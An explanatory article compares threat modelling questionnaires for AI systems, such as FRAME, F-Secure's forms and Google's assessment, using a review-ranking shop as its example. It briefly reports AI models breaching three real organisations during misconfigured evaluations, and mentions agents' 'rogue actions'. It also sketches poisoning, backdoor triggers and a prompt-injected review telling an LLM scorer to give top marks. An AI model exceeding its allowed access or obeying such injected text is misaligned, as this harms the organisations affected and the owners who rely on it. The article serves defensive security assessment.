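# Threat modelling questionnaires for AI systems

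## What a threat modelling questionnaire is

A threat modelling questionnaire is a set of questions about a particular system. The answers are used to select or rank the threats to that system. For an AI system, the questions cover what it decides and for whom, who can reach it, what kind of model it contains and where its data comes from. The respondent builds or runs the system and knows it well, but usually knows little about adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems and defences against them. The respondent gets a tailored threat model, which is a list of threats specific to that system.

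A threat model states who might attack a system, how, with what effect, and what the system's owners intend to do about it. Security practitioners often break the work into four questions: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what will we do about it, and did we do it well enough? *Threat Modeling in the Age of AI* (2024), a talk for practitioners, takes these questions from the Threat Modeling Manifesto. *Publish Your Threat Models! The benefits far outweigh the dangers* (2025) cites a white paper on the same framework written by Adam Shostack, author of the book *Threat Modeling: Designing for Security*.

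A questionnaire divides this work between its makers and the respondent. The makers compile a catalogue of attacks in advance, with the conditions each attack needs. The respondent, who knows the system best, describes it, and the answers determine which attacks apply. Some questionnaires also list countermeasures for each threat. No form can establish whether the resulting list is good enough, so someone has to check it against the system.

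Another way to describe a system is to draw it. *STRIDE-AI* (2026), which adapts an older scheme of threat types for ordinary software to AI, begins with a map of data flows from data collection to inference, when a trained model processes a new input. The analyst then goes through the threat types at each boundary on the map. This can produce a long list. Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system* reports that Microsoft's threat modelling tool proposed 96 threats for a drawing of a small demonstration system, and notes that engineers commonly complain of the noise. Sorting through so many threats takes knowledge that most respondents lack. A questionnaire requires less knowledge from them, but the threat model then omits any weakness that no question covers.

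### A shop that ranks its reviews

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025), a risk assessment framework for attacks on machine learning, describes a system that a real company uses to rank product reviews in an online shop. A model scores each review on qualities such as its content, usefulness and relevance. The shop displays the reviews in order of score, so the scores determine which opinions a potential buyer reads first. The researchers chose one threat actor (the specific kind of attacker under consideration) for this system, someone who can post reviews by posing as a legitimate buyer. This attacker learns about the model from where a review lands in the list and how long it takes to appear. The researchers withheld the company's name and its answers to their questionnaire.

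The remaining answers depend on the choice of threat actor. An employee who can open the training database poses different threats to the same shop, so the respondent would have to fill in the form again for that employee.

### The main attacks

In an evasion attack, the attacker crafts an input that the finished model gets wrong. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a malicious file or message that a detector fails to catch. In the shop, the attacker posts many versions of a review, checks where each one ranks, and keeps the wording that ranks higher, until praise for a favoured product is at the top of the page.

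Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker plants or alters training data so that the model learns something false. Marshall and colleagues describe an attacker who submits antivirus software as malware, so that the detector learns to treat that software as malicious. The shop is open to poisoning if it retrains its model on buyers' reviews, because the attacker's reviews then end up in the training data.

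A backdoor is a hidden trigger inside a model that otherwise behaves normally. For example, a particular symbol or phrase could make a model that scores reviews give any review a top score, however poor the rest of it is. *A security self-assessment questionnaire for machine learning-based systems* (Patel, 2021) counts backdoors as a kind of poisoning, whereas Marshall and colleagues describe a malicious contractor who trains the model and delivers it with the trigger built in. The two accounts imply different attackers, because someone who only posts reviews can influence the model only through its training data.

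In model extraction, an attacker queries a model and trains a copy of it on the inputs and responses. With a good copy of the shop's model, the attacker could predict a review's score before posting it, which makes extraction useful preparation for evasion. Google's *Risk Self Assessment* distinguishes extraction from exfiltration, which is the theft of the model itself.

Membership inference reveals whether a particular record was in the training data. This may matter little for the shop's reviews, most of which are already public. But if a hospital trained a model on patient records, membership alone can reveal that a person was a patient. Marshall and colleagues class membership inference as a privacy issue, not a security issue, but include it because the two fields overlap.

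Resource-exhaustion attacks aim to slow or stop a system, not to change its judgements. Google calls them denial of ML service, in which the attacker overloads a system with queries that take a lot of computation to process. The buyer in the shop can time how long each review takes to appear, learn what slows the model down, and write reviews that delay everyone else's.

Prompt injection makes a model that follows instructions in text carry out commands its owner never intended. If the shop used a large language model as its scorer, a review might contain an instruction to award the highest mark. Neither Marshall and colleagues nor Patel lists prompt injection, although the 2019 document includes a similar attack, "neural net reprogramming", in which a specially crafted query makes a model perform a task its creator did not intend. None of the eleven questions about impact in FRAME mentions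 prompt injection either. Attacks that become prominent after a questionnaire is written are missing from its catalogue until someone revises it.

How many of these attacks are realistic depends on what the attacker can see. A white-box attacker has full access to the model, including its internal parameters and training data. A black-box attacker has no such access and instead sends inputs and studies either the responses or side effects such as processing time. Some black-box attackers receive a numerical score for each input, while others receive only a decision, which gives them less information. Shapira and colleagues also describe grey-box attackers, who have partial knowledge, such as a dataset similar to the one used in training. The shop's attacker works from the outside but might use public reviews as similar data.

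White-box access seems to be rare in practice. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) reports what access practitioners said their own systems allow. The most common pattern, at 32.8%, was access to queries and outputs; 25.1% allowed no access to data, queries, models or outputs, and 1.8% allowed access to all four. Yet white-box attacks make up 52% of the records Shapira and colleagues collected from the research literature. A generic list drawn from that literature would therefore include many attacks that outsiders cannot carry out on a typical system, and a few facts about access are enough to remove them.

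### Checklists, maturity scores and supplier forms

A threat modelling questionnaire is a set of questions about a system whose answers are used to identify threats to it. *ASRA-Q* (Yajima, Inui and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple version. A machine learning security expert lists the conditions that each attack needs, arranges them in a diagram called an attack tree, and writes a yes/no question for each condition. A developer then answers the questions and receives the assessment. *A New Approach for Machine Learning Security Risk Assessment* (2022), a conference poster on the same approach, states that the questions are about the system's specification, which a developer knows without security training.

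A control checklist is one of several forms that resemble a threat modelling questionnaire. It lists defences, and its result is a list of the missing ones. The same question can appear in both, so wording alone doesn't reliably distinguish them. If the shop does not filter its training data, that is a gap on a checklist regardless of who the attacker is. In a threat model, the lack of filtering makes poisoning easier, but this matters only to the extent that the attacker can get reviews into the training data.

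A maturity assessment grades an organisation. The SANS Institute's *Self-Assessment Tool* (2026) has 15 questions and places the organisation at one of five stages, from "Unaware" to "Optimizing". Its instructions say that a capability without documented evidence can be rated no higher than the second stage, which makes sense for grading an organisation. But the grade doesn't show who might attack a given model, since a shop and a hospital could reach the same stage and face quite different attacks.

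Buyers send supplier questionnaires to companies that want to sell to them, and use the answers to decide whether to sign. The person answering therefore has an interest in the outcome. The Institute for Ethical AI & Machine Learning's *AI-RFX Procurement Framework v1.0* lists criteria for buyers of machine learning systems, including security risk, accuracy and explainability.

Some questionnaires fit more than one of these categories. *AI Threat Modeling Solution* documents Comcast's Project GuardRail, which covers both a company's own AI applications and new outside vendors. Application developers complete a baseline assessment, with additional questions for some kinds of model, and can send their answers to a threat modelling team for review. When that team works out the threats, the questionnaire collects information for experts but does not reduce the need for them.

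The three forms that the security company F-Secure published in December 2021 are a good test of these distinctions, because they fall into different categories even though the company wrote them at the same time for the same purpose.

*Attack surface and vulnerabilities of the ML system* has 24 questions about training data, design, the training process and deployment. Nearly all are factual questions that a respondent can answer by checking, such as where the training data comes from or who produces the model's inputs. These are the right facts for a threat model, but the form does not give the respondent a list of threats. F-Secure hoped that people would come to understand their vulnerabilities by working through the questions, and planned to pool the answers to infer global trends. By the definition above, the form is half of a threat modelling questionnaire, because it leaves out the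 part that takes expertise, which is working out the threats from the answers.

*Security of the Machine Learning System* is a control checklist. Its 16 questions cover the assessments an organisation has carried out and the defences it has deployed, and it could answer yes to nearly all of them without revealing what its model does.

Only some of the 15 questions in *Risk and Impact Assessments* help establish which threats matter. The early ones mostly concern process, such as whether anyone has carried out a threat analysis. A respondent who needs a questionnaire to produce a threat model will presumably answer no. The later questions are more useful because they cover the context of use: what the system decides, for whom, in what setting, and what harm a wrong or leaked output would cause. If the training data contain nothing sensitive, for example, attacks that recover training data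 become a lower priority.

Google's self-assessment is another kind of hybrid. Ten of its 13 questions are about controls, but its output is a list of threats, which makes it a threat modelling questionnaire. The other three questions are about the system itself: how the organisation uses generative AI, whether sensitive user data go into its models, and whether it builds or deploys agents that can act on a user's behalf. With so few facts about the system, the self-assessment can tailor its list of threats only coarsely.

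### From Microsoft's review questions to FRAME

| Instrument | Made by | Meant for | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall and colleagues, 2019 | A Microsoft working group on engineering practices for AI | Security engineers and data scientists in a design review | Nothing automatic; each block of questions refers to related threats and their mitigations |
| Patel, 2021 | F-Secure, as part of the EU project SPATIAL | Managers, data scientists and security experts, with a form for each | No tailored list; pooled results on global trends |
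| Yajima and colleagues, 2023 | Researchers at Fujitsu and Waseda University | Developers of machine learning systems | An assessment derived from attack trees |
| Google, 2024 | Google | Security practitioners | Relevant risks and mitigated risks, with suggested controls |
| Shapira and colleagues, 2025 | Ben-Gurion University | System owners who know their system but not adversarial machine learning | Attacks ranked by a score from 0 to 10, with written scenarios for the top five |

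Over these six years, questionnaire designers built in the reasoning that participants had previously done themselves. Microsoft's questions were prompts for a conversation. Marshall and colleagues observe that the skills of security engineers and data scientists rarely overlap, and they wanted the two groups to be able to talk without learning each other's trade. Many of the questions are open, such as how a team would notice that someone had poisoned its data. A good discussion of that question may be worth more than any score, but it requires people who are able to discuss it. Microsoft's newer guide, *Threat modeling AI*, still refers readers to the earlier document for generative AI applications that handle sensitive data.

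Patel writes that awareness of these attacks was low and that few experts understood both security and machine learning. F-Secure responded by splitting the subject by profession, so that a manager or lawyer could consider the consequences and a data scientist the model's life cycle. The forms were part of SPATIAL, an EU-funded project on accountability, privacy and resilience in AI.

The Japanese researchers went further and put the expert's knowledge into the attack trees, so the expert does the work once and any number of developers can use it. *On the Risk Assessment Method against ML-specific Attacks for ML system developers* (Yajima, Inui and colleagues, 2023) added a companion method for estimating how much damage an attack would do. *SAIF Risk Assessment* (Adkins and Venables) describes Google's tool as producing an "instant and tailored checklist". SAIF is Google's Secure AI Framework,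 a set of practices for deploying AI models safely.

FRAME has the most elaborate questionnaire of the five, with 33 questions. Eleven concern the severity of different harms, 18 concern conditions that help or hinder an attack, and four concern the type of model, task, data and domain. ChatGPT rewords the questions to suit the system, so the shop's respondent reads about reviews where the original has "inputs". Software then automatically combines the answers with success rates from published attack research and ranks the attacks. Shapira and colleagues call FRAME the first practical and automated framework of its kind for diverse machine learning systems. That claim is fair for the ranking by published success rates, but less so for letting non-experts answer questions and receive an assessment, which ASRA-Q did two years earlier. Their bibliography lists none of the other four instruments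 in the table, so FRAME resembles earlier instruments such as Microsoft's more than it derives from them.

Newer tools have appeared in 2026. The main one, *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), is from the American research institute RAND and addresses developers, security experts and policy professionals, a wider audience than FRAME's. *AI Risk Map User Guide* (Szonyi, 2026) documents a browser tool with a six-step workflow that a business owner can complete alone. *CoSAI Wizards*, a set of six browser tools, includes an assessment of security controls. Its author has offered the set to the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group that Google helped to form, but CoSAI has not endorsed it.

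CoSAI's *Risk Map*, an open catalogue of AI risks and controls, used to include a self-assessment questionnaire for two "personas", or types of user. The project has since archived the questionnaire and replaced it with a "persona explorer".

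## What practitioners without security training can answer

All of these tools depend on a non-expert to answer the questions correctly. A non-expert here is someone who can state or look up the facts about a system that fall within their own job, but could not list the attacks on learning systems without help, or estimate how much effort each would take. A security engineer or a data scientist with ten years' experience can be a non-expert in this sense.

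### Different jobs leave different gaps

In the shop, the data scientist knows which reviews went into the training data and how often the team retrains the model, but may not know how many accounts one person can open. The product owner knows how a misleading ranking would affect sales and complaints, but may not know that the model learns from new reviews. The security engineer knows who can log in to the database and may assume that the same controls protect the model, but an attacker can post reviews through an ordinary buyer's account without breaking any of them.

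F-Secure split its forms by profession because of these gaps, and Patel describes the knowledge each form requires. Managers who complete *Risk and Impact Assessments* should understand general security concepts and risk management. *Security of the Machine Learning System*, the form on defences, requires solid knowledge of security practice. Only *Attack surface and vulnerabilities of the ML system* suits someone with no security training, because it requires knowledge of only machine learning and the system's architecture.

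Shapira and colleagues expect a single respondent to cover all of this for FRAME. They assume system owners are familiar with technical details such as "model type, data flows, security posture". Knowing the security posture, the overall state of a system's defences, is a lot to expect from someone without security training. In their trials, developers and researchers who worked closely with each system completed the questionnaire, so the results provide little evidence of how a product owner would manage. An organisation could divide the questions among several people, but it would have to reconcile their answers.

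### What practitioners know and what they confuse

The most detailed evidence on how practitioners think about attacks on machine learning systems comes from *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), which reports interviews with 15 people at European start-ups. Each participant drew the pipeline of a machine learning project, from collecting data to using the model's output, and considered where an attack might occur. The researchers then described particular attacks and asked how they would work against the project. Of the 14 participants who returned a background questionnaire, 12 had attended lectures or seminars on machine learning and six had attended them on security.

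Participants could describe their systems. Eleven of the 15 presented their project in chronological order or as a flow from one step to the next, and six pointed out that it might contain several uses of machine learning or several pipelines. Participants were much less sure about attacks. One started to reason about evasion but ended up discussing which keys the attacker would need. Another took "backdoor" to mean a malicious software library, but the researchers meant a trigger hidden in a model. A third thought that a poisoner would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure, although an attacker can poison some models by uploading data as a user.

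Confusing machine learning security with ordinary security is probably worse for a questionnaire than ignorance. Someone who has never heard of a backdoor may ask what it is, while someone who knows the word from ordinary security will answer confidently about the wrong thing. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), which summarises several studies of practitioners, notes that people who confuse the two fields can overestimate established security measures.

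Seven of the 15 participants also questioned whether a real attacker would have the motive or the ability to carry out the attacks, and four placed the responsibility elsewhere, for example with a client or another team. One participant, whose product let people upload images, dismissed poisoning because the team had not seen much of it yet. These doubts may be partly justified, since Bieringer and colleagues suggest that harmful attacks could still have been rare. However, another participant had seen criminals exploit gaps in AI systems to commit semi-automated fraud. The criminals probably did not know that researchers had a name for what they were doing.

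A larger survey from the same year, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), collected answers from 139 practitioners. Of these, 82% claimed knowledge of machine learning, 34.5% of security and 28.7% of adversarial machine learning. Only 17.3% claimed all three. The figures for practitioners in general are probably lower, because some respondents came from an online community for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library for testing models against attacks. Members of that community presumably know more about the subject than most. Nine other people looked at the questionnaire but declined to take part because they felt they knew too little, had not come across the topic or considered it irrelevant to their field.

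Recent evidence comes from much smaller groups. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals, of whom ten had worked in machine learning and nine in security. They report that concern about attacks was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning. For education, the p-values (the probability of seeing an association at least this strong by chance) were 0.017 for security and 0.101 for machine learning. For work experience, they were 0.035 and 0.056. These fall on either side of the usual 0.05 cut-off, but they are too close to support a distinction in a group of 12. Some participants came from a conference for women in cybersecurity, so the group may have leaned towards security.

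The same survey suggests that people form opinions about the security of kinds of model they have not used. Of the eight professionals with neural network experience, seven had used convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, and four saw potential security problems in them. Only one had used a generative adversarial network, in which one model generates data and another tries to tell it from real data, but four saw potential security problems there too. A respondent can therefore reliably report which model a system uses but have little basis for judging its security.

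People with security training may not know about attacks on machine learning either. Kakkad and colleagues also studied 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University, ten of whom specialised in information security. Nearly all had played capture-the-flag games, in which players solve security puzzles to find a hidden code. Nine had learned about attacks on websites from these games, but only one had learned about adversarial machine learning. The study doesn't directly compare industry and academia, because the professionals and the students answered different questions, but it suggests that a shop shouldn't assume its security engineer can answer every question.

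Practitioners may be better at recognising a relevant threat than at thinking of one. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three threat modelling methods to a small company's system, which uses large language models to process customers' emails and help produce market reports. Seven members of the development team then read a report on the results. They consistently named prompt injection, data poisoning and the disclosure of sensitive information as the most valuable threats, because the system accepts outside input and handles customers' data. One developer said "we wouldn't have caught" data leakage through cloud services. These responses are encouraging for any questionnaire that ends by describing threats in terms of the respondent's own system. But the researchers did the modelling themselves, so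 the study doesn't show that the developers could have supplied the answers such a questionnaire needs.

### Factual and judgement questions

Practitioners know their systems better than they know the attacks, so a questionnaire for them should ask factual questions wherever possible and few judgement questions, which require a security estimate.

Some questions about poisoning are easier than others for practitioners without security training to answer. F-Secure's attack surface form includes a question on how many customers contribute to the training data, and someone at the shop can count them. Shapira and colleagues ask how easy it is for the threat actor "to compromise the data used for training or retraining the model". To answer that, the respondent has to work out how a buyer's reviews get into the training data, estimate how many it would take to change the model's behaviour, and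 guess whether anyone would notice. Rewording the question for the shop doesn't remove the need for that estimate.

The shop can be exposed whether it has few customers or many. If three customers supply all the data, each can strongly influence the model. With three million, one customer's reviews have little effect, but the shop can't vet everyone, and one person may control hundreds of accounts. Questionnaire designers therefore have to decide in advance what each answer implies for each attack.

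One objection to FRAME's question is that it requires the expertise that the tool should supply. If the shop's data scientist believes, like one of the interviewees, that poisoning requires a break-in at a cloud provider, they will answer that poisoning is very hard. FRAME will then lower the score of an attack that any buyer could attempt. More awareness may not solve this, because even practitioners who know about the risks struggle to evaluate the security of their own models, according to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*.

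A defender of the question could reply that only the respondent can answer it. The people who write a questionnaire know how poisoning works in general, but only the shop's staff know that a moderator reads every review before training, or that the team stopped retraining last year. No fixed list of factual questions will cover every local control. A broad question about ease lets the respondent take all of them into account.

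Practitioners may know which controls a system has without being able to judge how well they work. Someone who works at a shop may know that a moderator reads its reviews, but can only estimate whether the moderator would catch a poisoned one, and working there doesn't make anyone good at that estimate. Kakkad and colleagues describe "clean label" poisoning, in which the attacker's examples look legitimate and carry correct labels, so even a careful moderator could approve all of them.

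Practitioners' reasons for their judgements also suggest a better way to ask about threats. Grosse and colleagues asked participants why they considered poisoning relevant or irrelevant to their work. The most common reason for irrelevance, given 14 times, was that outsiders had no access to the data. Another nine replies cited the system's particular use, and eight expressed doubts about the attacker. Respondents can check who has access to the data, so a questionnaire could ask about that directly and leave its makers to decide whether poisoning is relevant.

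F-Secure's forms already cover many of the facts needed to replace FRAME's question. In the table below, the questions about customers, labels and retraining come from the attack surface form, and those about filtering and access come from the form on defences. The other two columns apply these questions to the shop.

| Factual question | Who could check | Why it matters for poisoning |
|---|---|---|
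| How many customers contribute to the training data? | Data scientist | Helps to show how much of the data one buyer could supply |
| Can outsiders change the labels, for example through feedback? | Data scientist or product owner | Gives the attacker another route besides writing reviews |
| How often does the team retrain the model? | Data scientist | New reviews cannot poison a model that never learns from them |
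| Does anyone remove abnormal or inconsistently labelled data? | Data engineer | Makes crude poisoning harder |
| Who has access to the stored training data? | Security engineer | Matters greatly if the threat actor is an employee, less if it is a buyer |

The drawback of asking factual questions is that the questionnaire gets longer. If each of FRAME's 18 questions about the conditions for an attack became five factual questions, there would be 90. The real increase would be smaller, because one fact can be relevant to several attacks and some of the 18 questions are already factual, such as whether the system undergoes ongoing evaluation. A reasonable compromise is to ask the factual questions first and then a single judgement question, with space for a reason that a colleague can check.

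People who run a business can often judge well how severe a particular harm would be. The owners of the review system, for instance, considered attacks that slow it down less serious than manipulated scores, because users or administrators would soon notice a delay. That judgement requires knowledge of the shop and its customers, but very little knowledge of how the attack works.

Other questions seem factual but also require judgement. Grosse and colleagues asked whether participants had ever experienced a circumvention of their AI systems, and 24 said that they had. Only five of them described an attack on machine learning, and two of those doubted that anyone had acted deliberately. Six described data breaches, four described ordinary security incidents such as the theft of computing power, and nine gave too little detail to tell. To answer as the researchers intended, participants had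 to recognise what kind of incident had occurred as well as that something had gone wrong. It would be safer to ask participants what happened and have someone else classify it. The later survey of 271 practitioners, which found white-box access to be rare, also relied on respondents' own descriptions, but it is easier to check who can query a model than what caused an incident.

### How far to trust the answers

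Even a factual answer records what the respondent believes, which may be wrong. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The people running those tests would presumably have answered beforehand that no outside organisation was at risk. When a working group at ENISA, the European Union's agency for network and information security, published a questionnaire for sketching an organisation's risk profile, it warned readers not to confuse the result of "a mere questionnaire" with a full risk assessment (ENISA, 2008). The experts who evaluated FRAME reviewed the system descriptions, the threat actor and the results, but such checks won't necessarily catch a wrong answer, because it could still produce a plausible ranking.

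Some errors come from wishful thinking. Nine of the 15 people Bieringer and colleagues interviewed believed they had techniques in place that worked as defences, but the researchers did not assess whether these were effective. F-Secure's form on defences depends heavily on such beliefs. The respondent may also have built the system, and admitting a gap can mean extra work or an awkward talk with a manager. F-Secure eased this pressure by letting people answer anonymously. A company that wants to fix the gaps can't easily offer anonymity, but it can ask for evidence. For example, it can ask when the team last tested the model and what the test found, which is harder to make up than a yes to whether the model has been tested.

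People also leave out defences they have. Three interviewees had humans checking data or results for reasons unrelated to security. Three used explainable models, whose decisions people can inspect, but only one chose them as a defence. If a form asks the shop to list its defences against poisoning, the data scientist may leave out the colleague who reads reviews to improve their quality. The data scientist would mention that colleague if the form asked who reads the reviews before training.

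A questionnaire should offer "don't know" as an answer and have a rule for handling it. FRAME's questions about harm offer five levels from "very high" to "very low" and no way to decline. A respondent with no idea will probably choose "medium", which FRAME converts to the same number as a considered "medium". With a "don't know" option, the tool could refer the respondent to a colleague or a document, or calculate the result for both the best and the worst case. One interviewee at first said only that the countermeasures were "all in the API", the interface through which other software uses the model, but gave more detail after checking the documentation. It is also useful to learn that nobody can find the answer, because an organisation where no one knows whether outsiders can change the labels probably isn't controlling who does.

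Colleagues may give different answers about the same system. Bieringer et al. interviewed more than one person at each of three companies. At a business intelligence company, one participant worried mainly about theft of models and training data, while another thought poisoning more feasible. The study was not designed to compare colleagues, and the two may have had different projects in mind, so it can't show how common disagreement is. A company can check whether its own staff disagree by having two people answer separately. They can look up how often the model retrains, but if they disagree about how easy it is to poison, they need to explain their reasons, which may reveal a fact that one of them did not know.

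Another weakness of rating scales is that people can rate threats that make no sense. To check for this, Grosse and colleagues included an invented threat in which a pattern in the training data would delete the model after training. On average, the 139 participants rated it significantly less relevant than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern. A threat modelling questionnaire usually has one respondent per system, so a baseless rating can't be averaged out.

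Ratings also depend on who gives them. In the same survey, participants who claimed knowledge of adversarial machine learning were more concerned about individual attacks. This may be because they worked on more exposed systems. But if the knowledge itself raised their concern, the non-experts for whom Shapira and colleagues designed FRAME would tend to rate the same threats lower than experts would.

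Practitioners' ratings of a threat modelling method don't always match the results they have seen from it. The developers who worked with Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues rated the AI-as-a-Service framework above another method, ADMIn, for identifying important threats to their system. Yet ADMIn had identified prompt injection, which the developers counted among the most valuable findings, and the AI-as-a-Service framework had not. The researchers suggest that the AI-as-a-Service framework benefited from its more detailed threat descriptions, and that ADMIn's focus on attacks against models was less relevant to a company that doesn't develop its own. Only seven people gave ratings, so the difference could also be due to chance.

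Careful design can remove some of these problems. Before their survey, Grosse and colleagues tested the questions on 11 people over four rounds, and they randomised the order of multiple-choice options so that position would not influence the choice. A scale that runs from low to high has to stay in order, so its labels matter more. FRAME's harm questions give examples but don't define where "high" ends and "very high" begins, so two people who agree about the facts can still choose different levels. Its levels for the model's feedback to the attacker are clearer: full access, scores, decisions only and no feedback. Two people who look at the shop's review page should choose the same one.

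## Questions about the context of use

Patel puts the context of use at the start of a security assessment. An organisation first has to understand what a successful attack would do, given how it uses the system, and only then looks for threats and vulnerabilities. A questionnaire can break the context into five questions, which the shop might answer like this:

- What decision does the output feed? The order in which buyers see reviews.
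- Who relies on it? People deciding what to buy, and sellers whose sales depend on those people.
- Who gains from a wrong output? A seller whose product gets false praise at the top of the page, or one whose rival gets a false complaint there.
- What does failure cost? Buyers choose worse products, honest sellers lose sales, and people stop trusting the shop's reviews.
- Does a person check the output before it takes effect? Probably not, because a large shop has too many reviews to check each ranking by hand.

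The last question needs follow-up. A person who checks outputs reduces the harm only if they have time to look and can recognise a mistake without the model's help. Someone who glances at the shop's first page would notice gibberish at the top, but not a well-written false review. *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) suggests asking whether the organisation validates the model's outputs in any additional way, and whether it keeps logs in case someone challenges a decision.

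### Motive and harm

The context of use determines why anyone would attack the system and how much harm they would do. It is easy to confuse with the attack surface, which is every point where a threat actor can influence or observe the system, and which determines their opportunity to attack. If the shop ranked reviews of discontinued products, anyone could still post a review and see where it ranked, but nobody would gain much by manipulating the order. If the shop instead accepted reviews only from people who had bought the product, an attacker would have the same motive but would find the attack harder.

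*Security Threat Modeling for AI-Based System Architecture* (Marchal, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) uses a standard definition of risk that combines the harm an event would do with how likely it is. Context questions supply most of the information about harm, and attack surface questions supply most of the information about likelihood. The division isn't strict, because motive also affects likelihood. Someone with a lot to gain will try harder and for longer. Some facts also bear on both harm and likelihood. For example, buyers rely on a review's position in the list, and an attacker learns from that position as feedback.

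FRAME's trials suggest how much context can matter. Shapira and colleagues report a risk score of 2.849 out of 10 for the timing attack that delays the shop's reviews, and 6.127 for the same kind of attack on a satellite model that chooses which communication beams to activate. Delays do more harm on the satellite because they degrade service for its users in real time, while a late review is only a nuisance. Context may not explain the whole difference in scores, because the systems also differ in how easily an attacker can reach them.

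### FRAME's eleven questions about harm

FRAME's first eleven questions are about how severe the impact of a particular outcome would be. Q1 to Q3 concern integrity (whether outputs are correct), Q4 to Q7 concern the privacy of the training data and the model, and Q8 to Q11 concern availability (whether the system does its job when people need it). The company's answers are confidential, so the ratings below are only one plausible set for the shop.

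| Question | Outcome of the attack | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | Wrong scores for reviews the attacker chooses | Very high | False praise reaches the top of the page and buyers act on it |
| Q2 | A hidden trigger that always produces a wrong score | High | The same phrase would work for any product |
| Q3 | Wrong scores for a whole group of reviews, such as those on one topic | High | Buyers miss useful reviews and some sellers lose sales |
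| Q4 | Knowing whether a particular review was in the training data | Very low | Most reviews are public anyway |
| Q5 | Knowing general traits of the training data, such as favoured writing styles | Low | Makes it somewhat easier to write reviews that score well |
| Q6 | Obtaining some or all of the training reviews | Low | Would be higher if they included unpublished reviews |
| Q7 | A copy of the model | Medium | An attacker can predict a review's score before posting it |
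| Q8 | Slower scoring of all reviews | Medium | New reviews appear late across the shop |
| Q9 | Slower scoring of particular reviews | Very low | Other reviews still appear on time |
| Q10 | Slower or more expensive retraining | Low | The shop pays more and updates its model later |
| Q11 | Wrong scores for every review | Very high | The ranking becomes useless, although people would soon notice |

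The ratings broadly fit the views of the system's owners, who told Shapira and colleagues that integrity attacks posed the greatest risk because they could undermine the platform's credibility. The researchers list Q11 under availability, where it fits poorly, and one of their tables gives it an integrity code. A respondent can ignore the grouping and rate the outcome itself.

The privacy ratings depend on whether the training data contain anything that isn't already public, which someone at the shop can check. If the shop trained its model on reviews that moderators had rejected, some of those reviews might name employees or describe medical problems, and Q6 would deserve a much higher rating. FRAME's trial on an email security system shows a similar effect. The highest-scoring privacy attack in that trial, which reconstructs emails from the training data, scored 6.222, compared with 2.682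 for the only privacy attack in the shop's top five. Shapira and colleagues had not expected so much emphasis on privacy in the email system, and attributed it to regulatory requirements and the sensitive nature of email.

A weakness of all eleven questions is that they don't specify who suffers the impact. If a false review persuades someone to buy a bad product, the buyer loses money while the shop makes a sale. A respondent who thinks only of this month's revenue could honestly rate the impact as low. Patel describes a wider view of damage that includes harm to the business, its users and society.

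The questions also don't specify a time period. Breier and colleagues distinguish the immediate impact of an attack from its longer-term cost, such as lawsuits and customers who gradually leave. For the shop, the immediate impact of a few false reviews may be small, but the longer-term cost would be large if buyers eventually stopped believing any of its reviews. Two colleagues could rate Q1 differently just because one is thinking about this week and the other about next year. A questionnaire could avoid this by asking about the harm to each group separately and stating the period.

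A cautious respondent can also rate everything "very high", so the answers barely distinguish one attack from another. Breier and colleagues have the organisation give each asset and task a value from 1 to 100, then convert the values into shares of the total. Raising the value of one asset therefore lowers the share of all the others. This forces the organisation to prioritise, but it also hides the difference between an organisation where everything is critical and one where nothing is.

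None of FRAME's 33 questions is about the attacker's motive. The respondent can include a motive in the description of the threat actor, but the risk score combines only harm, the conditions for the attack and published success rates. Two equally harmful and feasible attacks can therefore get the same score even if only one would earn the attacker money.

### What F-Secure and Google ask

F-Secure's *Risk and Impact Assessments* groups its context questions by attack. Q9 and Q10 relate to poisoning and evasion, and cover whether the system contributes to decisions in critical areas and what would suffer if its output got worse. Q11 and Q12 relate to model theft, and cover whether the business needs to keep the model secret and whether anyone has considered how people might misuse it. Q13 to Q15 relate to attacks that reveal training data, and cover how sensitive and commercially valuable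 the data are.

A manager at the shop could answer most of these questions without knowing how the attacks work. Review ranking probably falls outside the critical areas, a decline in quality would affect buyers and sellers, and secrecy has some value because sellers who knew how the model worked could tailor their reviews to it. Q14 is about whether the model can reveal sensitive information, and it is harder because the manager may know that the data are sensitive but not whether an attacker could recover them from the model.

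The most useful question about who relies on the output is Q21 of a different form, *Attack surface and vulnerabilities of the ML system*, which asks "who or what" uses the model's predictions. The "what" matters because if the output goes straight into another program, nobody checks it before it takes effect. In the shop, software sorts the reviews by score and buyers see the result.

Q21 is more informative when read with Q19 of the same form, which concerns who or what produces the model's inputs. When the people who supply the inputs differ from those who rely on the outputs, the first group may gain by misleading the second. For example, reviewers write for buyers, but some of them work for sellers. Similarly, senders write the messages that an email filter sorts, and recipients rely on its decisions. If a company's own sensors supply the inputs and its own engineers read the outputs,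 comparing the two answers doesn't reveal an obvious attacker, so the respondent has to consider sabotage or revenge instead. F-Secure asks data scientists to answer Q21 and managers to answer the questions about damage, so someone has to combine the two sets of answers.

Google asks mainly about the organisation and lets it choose more than one description of how it uses generative AI. This question is useful because an organisation's role affects which threats it can address. A company that trains its own model can control the training data, while one that pays to use another firm's model has to rely on that firm.

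The results of Google's assessment link the question about agents that act for users to the risks of prompt injection, sensitive data disclosure, and "rogue actions", which are unintended actions that a model carries out through connected software. But none of the 13 questions covers what an output is used to decide or how much harm a mistake would do. A hospital that runs a public symptom checker and an internal tool for summarising meetings would have to describe them together or complete the assessment twice.

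### One form for each threat actor

FRAME requires a new form for each threat actor because, as Shapira and colleagues explain, actors may differ in their capabilities, knowledge and objectives. If an employee can easily alter the training data and a buyer can hardly do so, an average rating of "medium" would be wrong for both.

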